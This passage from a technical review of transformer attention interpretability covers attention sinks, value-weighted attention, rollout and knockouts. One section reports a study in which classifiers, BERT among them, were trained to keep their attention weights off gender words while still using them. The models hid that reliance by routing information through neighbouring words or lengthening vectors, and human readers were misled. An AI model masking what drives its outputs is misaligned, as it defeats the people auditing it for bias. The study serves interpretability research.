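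The test can also miss a sink that has just moved, because the sinks to block are chosen from the previous step. This isn't a problem for Llama's first-token sink, which doesn't move.

Other evidence supports the view that causal models depend on their sinks. For example, Llama-2-13B's performance collapsed when Xiao and colleagues dropped its first tokens. The diffusion models are probably less sensitive to losing a single sink, but the gap between 1–3 points and 83 points overstates the difference.

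Rulli and colleagues propose two reasons for this robustness. Every position can attend to the whole text, so information has other paths when one token is unavailable. The model also fills in only the tokens it is most confident about, so a position that depends heavily on a masked sink can wait for a later step. They didn't test either reason. Making a model fill positions in a fixed order would test the second. In LLaDA, a position can wait only until the end of its block, because the model must complete each block before it starts the next.

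Another possible reason is that the sinks are interchangeable. A partly filled text contains many masks and often several newlines, and any of these tokens may work equally well if a head only needs somewhere to put unused attention weight.

### Adding a fixed sink

In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found signs that sinks in diffusion models also work as no-ops. They compared the value vectors of 10,000 sink tokens with those of 10,000 other tokens. In LLaDA, the average length was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens. In Dream, it was 3.15 for sinks and 7.79 for other tokens. A head that attends to a sink therefore usually adds less to the residual stream, though it still adds something.

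They then trained diffusion models with an extra token at the start of every text. Every position could attend to this token, but the token could attend only to itself. Without that restriction, it would collect information from the text, as BERT's opening marker does. For comparison, they trained models with gates on the heads' outputs, a remedy for sinks in causal models. The table gives the average over their eight tests of common sense, reading and maths.

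| Model | Standard | Extra token | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, from Qwen2.5 | 40.6 | 45.8 | 42.9 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, from Qwen2.5 | 53.9 | 55.4 | 47.2 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, from scratch | 34.4 | 39.9 | 37.7 |

The extra token improved all three averages, but each model did slightly worse on at least one test. The gain was much smaller in the larger model, which was also trained on more data. Zhang and colleagues didn't train any models as large as LLaDA or Dream.

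In further tests on the smaller Qwen2.5 model, the token worked about as well at the end of the text as at the start, and two or four tokens did no better than one. The token also worked with its value fixed at zero in every layer, with scores within 1 point of the normal version on five tests, so the benefit must have come from giving the model a place to put attention.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to stability, arguing that moving sinks disrupt generation. However, the extra token is both a stationary sink and a token dedicated to doing nothing. The standard models had neither, so either could explain the gain. Training with a zero-value token that changes position at every step would show whether the movement itself disrupts generation.

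Zhang and colleagues' result is compatible with the masking test. Rulli and colleagues masked single sinks in trained models, which could still use other tokens as sinks, while Zhang and colleagues gave models a better sink throughout training. Heads may well require a place for unused attention, but not a particular token.

### Sinks in image models

Image diffusion transformers also update all positions together over many steps, but they start from noise instead of masks. In Stable Diffusion 3, tokens from the prompt and tokens for parts of the image attend to one another. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) removed sinks from this model by finding the strongest sink in each head at each step and blocking it within that same step. This works even when the sinks move between steps.

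One test blocked attention sinks in layer 12, where the strongest sink received about 9.5 percent of the attention. It used 553 prompts and the same random seed with and without blocking. A standard score for how well the image matches the prompt changed by only −0.0005, which was not significant. Blocking sinks in three layers made no significant difference either.

Blocking the strongest sink in layer 12 did change how the images looked. Across 64 prompts, the change was about six times as large as from blocking a random token (0.347 compared with 0.053 on a measure of visual difference). Wu and Summa also found that a score trained on human preferences fell more when they blocked ten sinks than when they blocked ten random tokens, and the gap was larger with 50. The sinks seem to influence which image the model produces, even though it can produce a suitable one without them.

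Accuracy on GSM8K can hide the same kind of effect in language models, because a model could write a completely different solution after losing a sink and still reach the correct answer. But Wu and Summa changed at most three layers, while Rulli and colleagues changed every layer, so the image results can't show that a model could do without sinks in every layer.

Nearly all the sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 were text tokens. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found a similar preference for text. Five tokens from the template around the prompt received 19 percent of the attention from image positions, compared with 4.6 percent for the prompt's content tokens. The paper concludes that these template tokens are registers, where the model keeps information about the prompt's meaning, rather than no-ops, even though the template is the same for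 every prompt. If several tokens hold such information, blocking one might do little harm, so robustness to losing a single sink doesn't prove that sinks hold no information.

### What masked positions contribute

A mask token contains no text, but after a few layers its vector can hold a partial prediction of the missing token. He, Welleck and Fried (2026), in *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, tested whether other positions use these predictions. They trained a standard diffusion model and one in which no other position could read a masked position.

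Accuracy fell from 80.2 to 68.1 percent on Sudoku and from 96.9 to 71.5 percent on Zebra logic puzzles. In Sudoku, the number in one empty cell often depends on the possibilities for other empty cells, so it makes sense that masked positions exchange information. The restricted model processed about half as many tokens, because it could leave out masks that it wasn't about to fill.

The restriction also stopped filled-in tokens from attending to masks. The loss therefore measures the value of all attention to masked positions, including any use of them as sinks. In a third type of model, He and colleagues could choose how many other masked positions the next prediction could draw on. Sudoku accuracy rose with that number, without retraining.

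Masks can also lower accuracy. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 solved examples, only 10 of them relevant to the question, and asked for a one-token answer. Adding masks after the answer position steadily lowered LLaDA's accuracy, although these positions had no bearing on the answer. Dream lost 6 to 8 points with about 20 extra masks but was more robust overall. Unlike the masks in a Sudoku, the extra masks didn't stand for unknowns that constrain one another. Piskorz and colleagues measured accuracy, so their result doesn't show that heads attended to the extra masks.

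They also found that both models did best when the relevant examples were close to the masked answer, and that Dream generally did better with examples to the left of the answer. Being able to attend to every position evidently doesn't make a model use them all equally. Dai and colleagues, by contrast, found that diffusion models were less sensitive than causal ones to where a relevant document stood among irrelevant ones. They attribute this to the shifting attention, but the models also differ in their training. The findings may disagree because finding one document is a different task from learning a rule from ten examples.

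### Heads that use later positions

In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) identified heads that use later tokens in diffusion models with up to three layers and no MLPs. They repeated a sequence of 256 random tokens and masked some tokens in one copy. An induction head in a causal model can build its query from the current token, but at a masked position that token is hidden, so the query has to come from neighbouring tokens.

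In each model analysed, one head in the first layer attended from the mask to the previous token, and another attended from the mask to the next token. Induction heads in the second layer then matched these neighbours with those in the other copy and attended to the missing token there, much as the protein models described earlier did. In two-layer models, the induction heads put between 25 and 56 percent of their attention on that token.

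In two-layer diffusion models, repetition made the correct token about 62 times as probable when the complete copy came first and about 59 times as probable when it came second. Disabling the main previous-token head reduced this gain by a factor of 8 to 12, and disabling the main next-token head reduced it by a factor of 5 to 8. When the models could see only the neighbours to the left of the mask, repetition made the correct token 9 times as probable, compared with 32 times in a matching causal model. The diffusion models did better than the causal model only when they could see both sides of the mask.

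Catruna and Radoi also found that the models represent how much of the text is still masked. After the first attention layer, a simple linear formula could estimate the share of masks from the vector at a single position. A head with diffuse rows could provide this information, because all masks have the same value in the first layer and an even average contains that value in proportion to their number. Patching the part of the vector that encodes this share from a heavily masked text into a lightly masked one made the model's prediction less certain, on average by about 40 percent of the difference in uncertainty between the two texts.

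## Does a large attention weight mean that much information moved?

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds up the results, so a large weight on a very short vector contributes little. In "Birds sing at dawn", the head described at the start had weights of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08 at "dawn". Suppose another head has the same weights, but its value vectors have the lengths shown in the table after the output matrix converts them.

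| Token | Weight | Length of value | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.61 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| sing | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 |
| at | 0.08 | 3 | 0.25 |
| dawn | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |

"Birds" has the brightest cell in the row but contributes the least, while "at" contributes the most with a weight of only 0.083 before rounding. The two heads' attention maps would look identical.

### Multiplying weights by value lengths

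Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the last column of this table instead of the weights. For a head at position i reading position j, the measure is

‖A_ij (W_O W_V x_j)‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. They applied it to BERT on 992 of the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used. Within a typical head, the lengths of the converted values varied by about 22 percent around their average. In the head with the widest spread, the longest was 13 times as long as the shortest.

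The lengths tend to be small where the weights are large. If their 22 percent variation were random, it would hardly change a map, because the weights vary far more. For the SEP marker, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, where −1 would mean that the value always gets shorter as the weight rises. It was −0.34 for the opening marker, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. When Kobayashi and colleagues averaged contributions instead of weights, the markers and punctuation generally contributed little and no longer stood out. This supports Clark and colleagues' inference from gradients that attention to SEP is a no-op.

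Common words also contribute less than their weights suggest. Across BERT's vocabulary, a word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its value vector and only 0.06 with its attention weight. Without markers, commas or full stops, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. So on average, BERT's heads limit the contribution of words such as "the" mainly by giving them short value vectors rather than low weights.

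A translation model allows an independent check, because people can mark which source word each translated word corresponds to. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer and matched each English word with the German word that had either the largest weight or the largest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 percent with weights and 25.0 percent with contributions, compared with 28.4 percent for fast_align, a standard word-matching program. The rates for weights and contributions come from matching German words to the English word the model had just read. Matching them to the word it was about to write gave higher error rates, 47.7 percent with weights and 41.4 percent with contributions.

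The length of a contribution doesn't show its direction. If the contributions of "sing" and "at" in the example pointed in opposite directions, they would nearly cancel, even though each is much longer than the contribution of "Birds". For a whole layer, Kobayashi and colleagues therefore add up a token's contributions from all heads before measuring the length.

The measure also leaves out what the token's vector already contained. In a follow-up, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), the same researchers included the residual stream and the normalisation of vectors, and found that attention between tokens changes a model's vectors less than earlier work had assumed. Even the largest contribution in its row can be small compared with the vector it is added to.

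### One column, two mechanisms

The difference between weight and contribution matters most when an attention map shows a column. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows that two mechanisms can produce the same column. One is the no-op, in which the sink's value vector is close to zero. The other is a broadcast, in which the sink's value vector has ordinary length and the head adds it to many tokens.

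For a no-op, they prove a limit on the length of the sink's value. Suppose that each position in some group puts at least 1 − ε of its weight on token s, and that the head's output at each of these positions is at most δ long. If V_max is the length of the longest value in the text, then

‖v_s‖ ≤ (δ + εV_max) / (1 − ε)

If a head attends almost entirely to one token, the sink, and still outputs almost nothing, the sink's value vector must be short. The proof splits the output into the sink's part and the rest. The other tokens share at most ε of the weight, so the rest has length at most εV_max. Since the whole output has length at most δ, the sink's part has length at most δ + εV_max. The sink's part is also at least (1 − ε)‖v_s‖ long, so (1 − ε)‖v_s‖ ≤ δ + εV_max.

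Suppose a head puts 95 percent of its weight on the sink, its outputs are at most 0.1 long, and the longest value vector among the other tokens has length 2. The sink's value vector can then be at most 0.21 long. If the sink gets only 50 percent of the weight, the limit rises to 2.2, which is longer than any other token's value vector, so the small outputs don't show that the sink's vector is short. A moderately bright column could belong to a head whose outputs are small because its value vectors cancel.

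If a broadcast puts nearly all the weight at every position on one token, the head's output at each position is nearly a multiple of that token's value. A matrix with these outputs as rows has a rank of almost one, meaning that a single vector, scaled differently for each row, reproduces nearly all of it. Fesser and colleagues measure this with the stable rank, which is 1 when a single direction accounts for everything and increases as more directions contribute. A broadcast doesn't necessarily make tokens more alike, because adding exactly the same vector to every token leaves the differences between them unchanged.

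### Two tasks that require different sinks

Fesser and colleagues trained small models on two artificial tasks to see whether each mechanism appears when a task requires it. In both tasks, the input is 32 random vectors.

In the no-op task, a single head must output zero for vectors that point towards a fixed direction and reproduce the others. The trained head used one position as a sink with a value close to zero. Sinks formed fastest when about half of the vectors required a zero output, but they also formed when the share was 10 or 90 percent.

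The researchers ran their interventions on a variant with an extra role for the first position, which the model could use as a sink without having to produce an answer there. Some positions had to leave the layer unchanged, so the head should add nothing to them. Others had to become zero, so the head had to cancel what was there. The positions that had to stay unchanged put 99.3 percent of their attention weight on the sink, while those that had to become zero put 1.2 percent on it. The sink's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.87 for an ordinary value vector.

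In the broadcast task, a model with two attention layers must find the vector that points furthest in a fixed direction and add a rotated copy of it to every position. The position of this source vector varies between inputs. Both layers attended to it, with average weights of 93 and 97 percent.

The table shows the error after each intervention on the sink. For the broadcast task, the interventions are in the second layer.

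| Change | Error in no-op task | Error in broadcast task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Sink's value set to zero | 0.02 | 3.07 |
| Sink's value replaced with a sink's value from another input | 0.02 | 1.95 |
| Sink's value replaced with an ordinary value from another input | 0.50 | 2.01 |
| Attention to the sink removed | 0.14 | 2.27 |

In the no-op task, deleting the sink's value changes nothing, but deleting the attention to the sink does harm because the weight then moves to tokens with ordinary values. Attention to the sink is useful because it moves no information. Giving the sink an ordinary value does the most damage, which confirms that the link can carry a large update when the sink has such a value.

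In the broadcast task, the two replacements caused similar errors for different reasons. Replacing the sink's value with the value of another input's source made the output nearly correct for that other input, and the error measured against that input's source fell from 1.91 to 0.23. Replacing it with an ordinary value from the other input raised that error to 2.12. The sink's value therefore carries the specific content that the model broadcasts.

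The first layer of the same model had a similar column. Setting the sink's value to zero there raised the error to 4.37, even more than in the second layer. But swapping in another input's source value only reduced the error measured against that input's source from 1.91 to 1.87. The model's output depended on the first layer's sink, but the sink did not carry the content that reached the output. In another model trained on the task, the first layer did the broadcasting, and in the second layer each token mostly attended to itself.

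### Sinks in large image models

Fesser and colleagues looked for both mechanisms in large vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. These models use non-causal attention and add a token called CLS, which collects information about the whole image. In DINOv2, a family of image models from Meta, CLS is the main sink in early layers, and individual patches are the main sinks in deeper ones. Sinks are also concentrated in certain heads. In DINOv2-L, some heads had a sink for nearly 80 percent of images, while neighbouring heads never had one.

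The researchers then plotted every sink in the larger DINOv2-G by the length of its value relative to those of other tokens and by the stable rank of the head's output. The sinks fell into two clusters. In the early and middle layers, the values were less than a fifth of the usual length, as expected for a no-op. In deeper layers, the values had ordinary lengths and the outputs had a stable rank of about one, as expected for a broadcast. A version of DINOv2-G with registers, which are extra tokens that contain no part of the image, also had both kinds. Most of its sinks were registers, and most of these were no-ops.

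Interventions supported the division. For the sinks that looked like no-ops, setting the value to zero or using a sink's value from another image hardly changed the patches' last-layer vectors. Inserting an ordinary value or removing attention to the sink changed them much more. For the sinks that looked like broadcasts, both zeroing the value and removing the attention had large effects.

But replacing a broadcast sink's value with the same head's average sink value, or with one from another image, had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary value. These heads therefore broadcast largely the same vector for every image. The vector is substantial, reaches many patches, and matters to the model, but it contains little about the image in question. So the value-weighted measure can also overstate how much information moved, since even a large weight on a long value can deliver a nearly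 constant vector.

Fesser and colleagues also trained four image models with different designs. Adding a gate to the heads' outputs reduced the number of no-op sinks per image from 0.25 to zero but raised the number of broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. Combining the gate with a separate path for shared information and a penalty on broadcasting through attention lowered the number of broadcast sinks to 0.53. A column can therefore remain even when a model has another way to do nothing. But the no-op counts depend heavily on how a sink is defined. They counted a head if at least 90 percent of positions put half their weight on the same token. When they required this of every position, the standard model had at most 0.02 no-op sinks per image, so the gate had almost none to remove.

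### The same test in language models

All of the large-scale evidence from Fesser and colleagues comes from image models, but earlier results cover parts of the same test in language models. The first token's value vectors in Llama-3-8B are short, which matches the no-op pattern. Fu and colleagues found negligible loss when they set the first token's value to zero, which also fits the pattern, as does BERT's SEP marker.

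The markers between images in Qwen2.5-VL look more like a broadcast, since each adds a shared component to all the tokens of its image. Full stops and commas that carry the sentiment of a phrase may be another case.

The diffusion language models are harder to classify. On average, a sink's value vector was 31 percent as long as those of other tokens in LLaDA and 40 percent as long in Dream. For their image models, Fesser and colleagues counted a sink as a no-op below 20 percent and as a broadcast above 50 percent, so both averages fall between the thresholds. The averages could come from sinks with value vectors of intermediate length or from a mixture of no-ops and broadcasts. Telling these apart would require measuring the lengths in individual heads and the rank of each head's output, and swapping sink values between texts.

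### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers disagreed about a stronger claim, that the words with the largest weights are the reason for a model's output. Most of the models they studied were small classifiers, not transformers. In a typical one, a recurrent network reads the text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. One attention layer then averages these vectors, using a single row of attention weights for each text, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive.

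In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both claims on sentiment, news topics, medical records, question answering and logical inference.

For the first test, they ranked the words in each text by attention weight and by gradient, which estimates how much a small change to a word would change the prediction. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 if they are unrelated. The task averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the recurrent network and from 0.48 to 0.84 for a simpler network that processes each word separately. Deleting words one at a time gave a similarly weak match for the recurrent network.

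They then changed the weights of trained models while keeping the word vectors fixed. In one negative review, most of the weight was on "waste". A computer search found weights that instead emphasised "was" and produced practically the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the predicted probability by only 0.006 in the median case. Such results were common, but when a model recognised diabetes in a medical record, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words in the record are decisive.

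In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) took text classifiers with five or ten possible answers, set one attention weight to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Removing the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But for 84 to 90 percent of texts, neither removal changed the decision, even though the last attention layer in these models typically weighted only a handful of sentences.

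They next removed weights in order of importance, ranked either by attention or by gradient, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model with a network that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models with no such network, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Much of the problem therefore arises before the attention layer. If the vector at "waste" already contains information from the whole review, and the vectors at other words contain information about "waste", the weight on a vector can't be attributed to a single word.

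### A reply, and weights trained to mislead

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the experiments with altered weights. A model computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the model. The experiments bypassed that component by choosing new weights separately for each text, so they don't show that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

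Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news task and from 0.942 to 0.934 on another, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on a diabetes task. If equal weights work as well as learned ones, it isn't surprising that shuffled weights do too, and we learn little from that result about tasks where attention matters. They also trained the same model from eight random starting points and found that, for some texts, the weights varied considerably without anyone trying to change them.

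In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately and can't learn from context. Arbitrary weights shouldn't help this model. The table shows its F1 scores. The last row uses weights from a model they trained to make the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible.

| Weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
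|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model more than its own learned weights did, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. The deliberately different weights were much worse on three of the four datasets. Still, the model that produced them scored about as well as the original model on every dataset except diabetes, where its F1 score was 0.690 instead of 0.775. This confirms that two trained models can largely agree on predictions while disagreeing on attention. The difference in attention was less extreme than in Jain and Wallace's search, where nearly all the weight could end up on one arbitrary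 word.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on what people want from an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one describes what the model did. Their tests partly support using the weights as a guide to relevant words, but don't establish that the weights are faithful.

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) deliberately trained classifiers to put little attention weight on certain words, such as those that reveal a person's gender, by adding a penalty for attending to them. The models still used these words to make predictions, usually with little loss of accuracy. In a study with human participants, the altered weights misled people into thinking that a biased model ignored gender.

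The models got around the penalty in several ways. Recurrent networks passed the information to neighbouring words, which the penalty didn't cover. When the researchers blocked that route, models tended to lengthen the penalised words' vectors, so that even a small weight produced a large contribution. Value-weighted attention could reveal the longer vectors, but it would miss information that had already moved to another word.

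### What carries over to current language models

The numbers from these experiments don't transfer directly to language models. Serrano and Smith point out that they didn't test models with several heads or with tokens that attend to one another, and Jain and Wallace limit their conclusions mainly to recurrent networks. Different weights can also easily give the same result in a classifier with two possible answers, but probably less easily in a language model, which has to assign probabilities to a whole vocabulary. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that the Jain and Wallace task with the widest choice of answers, question answering on news articles, was hard to manipulate by shuffling the weights.

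The mixing problem carries over to transformers and grows with depth, because each layer attends to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. Pruthi and colleagues' result also applies, since BERT was among the models they trained. Ordinary language models aren't trained with a penalty that encourages hiding information, but the experiment proves that a low weight isn't enough to show that a model ignores a word. Redundancy also carries over, so removing the token with the largest weight may change nothing.

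Attention weights are still far from arbitrary in current models. Llama 3 lost little accuracy when Jiang and colleagues computed only the strongest columns and diagonals of its maps, so the weak cells evidently contribute little in total, at least for most tasks. Knockouts by Geva and colleagues showed that some individual links matter a great deal. In a recent review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) write that researchers responded to the dispute by moving from reading attention maps to testing heads by intervention, using the maps as a source of hypotheses.

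An attention weight shows how one head mixed the values available to it. It is computed only from queries and keys, which, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026), capture where information comes from, not what moves. The weight therefore doesn't show whether the value vector was long or short, or whether it held anything specific to the text. It also doesn't show whether the model's output would have been different without that value.

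## How do the maps of single layers combine into a route through the model?

From the second layer on, a position's vector can contain information from other tokens, so a head that attends to a comma may be copying information about a noun. Each attention map shows one step, and information often takes several steps to reach the position where the model makes its prediction.

Suppose a text contains a noun, a comma and a last word, in that order. In layer 1, the comma attends to the noun with weight 0.8 and to itself with weight 0.2, while the last word attends only to itself. In layer 2, the last word attends to the comma with weight 0.9 and to itself with weight 0.1. If each layer replaced a position's vector with the weighted average of the vectors it attends to, the noun would make up 80 percent of the comma's vector after layer 1. The last word would then take 90 percent of its vector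 from the comma in layer 2, so the noun's share would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, even though the last word's weight on the noun is zero in both maps.

Multiplying the two maps as matrices does this calculation for every pair of positions. It adds up the routes from j to i through every intermediate position k:

(A₂A₁)_ij = Σ_k (A₂)_ik (A₁)_kj

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, turned this idea into a method called attention rollout. The residual stream keeps each position's old vector and adds the attention output to it, so multiplying the maps alone exaggerates how much moves. Rollout therefore averages each map with the identity matrix, which has 1 on the main diagonal and 0 elsewhere, before multiplying:

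R = (½A_L + ½I) … (½A₂ + ½I)(½A₁ + ½I)

Here A_L is the map of the last layer, averaged over its heads. In the example, 0.4 of the comma's vector now comes from the noun, and 0.45 of the last word's vector comes from the comma, so the noun's share of the last word's vector is 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18.

| Source of the last word's vector | Noun | Comma | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 map alone | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
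| Product of both maps | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Rollout | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The fall from 0.72 to 0.18 comes entirely from assuming that attention and the residual stream contribute equally in each layer. The proportions vary in a real model, and Kobayashi and colleagues' later work on BERT suggests that attention often contributes less than half.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each averaged weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the most that could flow between two positions. A single route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the noun in the example scores 0.40, the smaller of 0.45 and 0.40. On long texts, attention flow takes much longer to compute than rollout.

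To test both methods, they trained a six-layer non-causal model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key". They replaced one word at a time with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. They then compared the resulting ranking of words with the rankings from attention. The table gives average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences.

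| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of that layer | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout up to that layer | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow up to that layer | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow are both far better than the last layer's own weights, but the first layer's weights, which need no tracing, do almost as well as either. Their advantage over the last layer's weights also nearly disappeared in DistilBERT, a small version of BERT trained to classify sentiment. At its last layer, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for the weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

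### What rollout leaves out

Like attention weights, rollout leaves out the value vectors, so it can give a large share to a sink that adds almost nothing. It averages the heads, so when two heads add opposite vectors, it counts both even though the vectors cancel. It also leaves out the MLPs, which can change a position's vector between attention layers.

Rollout also assumes that all the information at a position moves together. But the head that reads the comma in layer 2 might copy only the part of the vector that marks a clause boundary. In that case, no information about the noun would reach the last word, however large the product of the attention weights.

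Abnar and Zuidema warn that in causal models both methods favour early tokens, and recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can read. Rollout can also become less informative as it covers more layers. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) studied transformers that predict a person's age from blood chemistry and other measurements, with one token per measurement, and found that the rows of the rollout table became more alike with depth. When all rows are nearly the same, the table shows which tokens the model draws on overall, but no longer which position draws on which. Biccari and colleagues point out that this convergence can result from multiplying the maps, so it isn't by itself evidence of learning.

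An early successor to rollout, *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), combines the maps with gradients and removes negative contributions. This gives a separate result for each answer the model could choose, whereas rollout gives the same result for all of them.

### Tracing vectors instead of weights

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, trace routes backwards from the prediction using the vectors that the model adds together. At each step, these are the previous residual-stream vector, the MLP output and, for every head, the weighted value from each position it attends to. They keep only contributions above a chosen level of importance, then repeat the step from the positions and layers those contributions came from.

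If a vector y is the sum of contributions z₁, z₂ and so on, the importance of z_j is proportional to

max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z_j − y‖₁, 0)

where ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in y. A contribution scores highly if it is close to the total. For example, the contributions (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (0, 1). The first two cancel and score 0, so the third gets all the importance. This solves rollout's problem with cancelling heads, but the score doesn't predict what an intervention would do. Deleting the first contribution would change the total to (−2, 1), although its importance is 0.

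Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with sets of heads that other researchers had found in GPT-2 small by activation patching. One task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The routes consisted largely of the heads that patching had identified, along with general-purpose ones such as previous-token heads. These extra heads disappeared from the routes when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for similar prompts with three different names. Tracing 50 examples took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching.

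They also found that the result of such a comparison depends on the contrasting prompt. In "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. Changing 32 to 01 hardly altered which heads were important, because the model still had to avoid 00. Changing 32 to 00 made the heads that compare the numbers less important.

The routes through Llama-2-7B showed that, in most layers, attention and MLPs added almost nothing to the vector at the first full stop in a text. Later tokens attended to that full stop as they did to the opening marker. This happened even when the full stop belonged to an abbreviation, such as "St." in "St. Thomas". A map of one layer would not have revealed this pattern.

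### Blocking links in factual recall

Tracing shows how the model built a vector, while knockouts test which links a prediction depends on. Geva and colleagues ran knockouts on GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. For each model, they used about 1,200 factual prompts that it answered correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by".

Geva and colleagues also blocked the last position from attending to the non-subject words, which express the relation ("is owned"). This lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 percent. Blocking these words had its largest effect in earlier layers than blocking the subject did, whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation before it retrieves the answer from the subject.

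By then, the vector at the last subject token holds much more than that token's own meaning. Geva and colleagues converted this vector into a ranking of all tokens in the vocabulary. In GPT-2, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Zeroing the output of ten early MLPs at this position reduced that share by about 88 percent, while zeroing attention there reduced it by less than 30 percent. So when "by" attends to "Music", much of the information available there came from the MLPs, which rollout leaves out.

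In 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position had the answer as its top token. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this share to 30.2 percent, and blocking attention to everything except the subject reduced it to 31.5 percent. When the last position could attend only to the first token, the share fell to zero, as expected if that token is a sink without useful content.

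*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) found similar patterns in Mamba models, which don't use attention. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in models based on Qwen, the early attention layers contribute more than the MLPs to recall at the last subject token. The order of the steps may therefore hold across more models than the division of work between attention and MLPs does.

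Since a knockout also shifts weight to other tokens, newer studies add controls:

- Khan and colleagues blocked other kinds of links in the same layers.
- *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) blocked the link to an item from the cultural group associated with it, and separately from a group that isn't.
- *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) hid every token except the first and the current one, so that heads could still use their usual sink.

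*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) cautions that the effect of a knockout depends on the choice of layers and prompts, and that blocking a link can make the right answer more probable by removing a competing signal. Knockouts can also miss information that takes many weak routes, and they don't show what passes through a link.

A task with more steps does not always produce a longer route. Liang and Pan extended their arithmetic task to four or more steps. The last number still reached the answer directly, but the vectors at the thought positions reliably revealed only the last one or two intermediate results.

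### Label words in few-shot prompts

A few-shot prompt contains solved examples, such as film reviews followed by "Positive" or "Negative", and ends with a new case. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Label Words are Anchors* that such label words work like the comma in the example above. In early layers the label words collect information from the text before them, and in later layers the last position reads that information from them.

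"Label Words Are Anchors" tested the first hop, from earlier tokens to the label words, in GPT2-XL and GPT-J on four classification tasks with one example per class. Stopping label words from reading any earlier token in the first five layers changed the models' answers considerably. Doing this in the last five layers, or to randomly chosen other words, had little effect. For the second hop, from the label words to the last position, the paper measured how well the last position's attention to the label words predicted the model's choice of label. The prediction score approached 0.8 in deep layers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This result is only a correlation, so it is weaker evidence than the blocking experiment.

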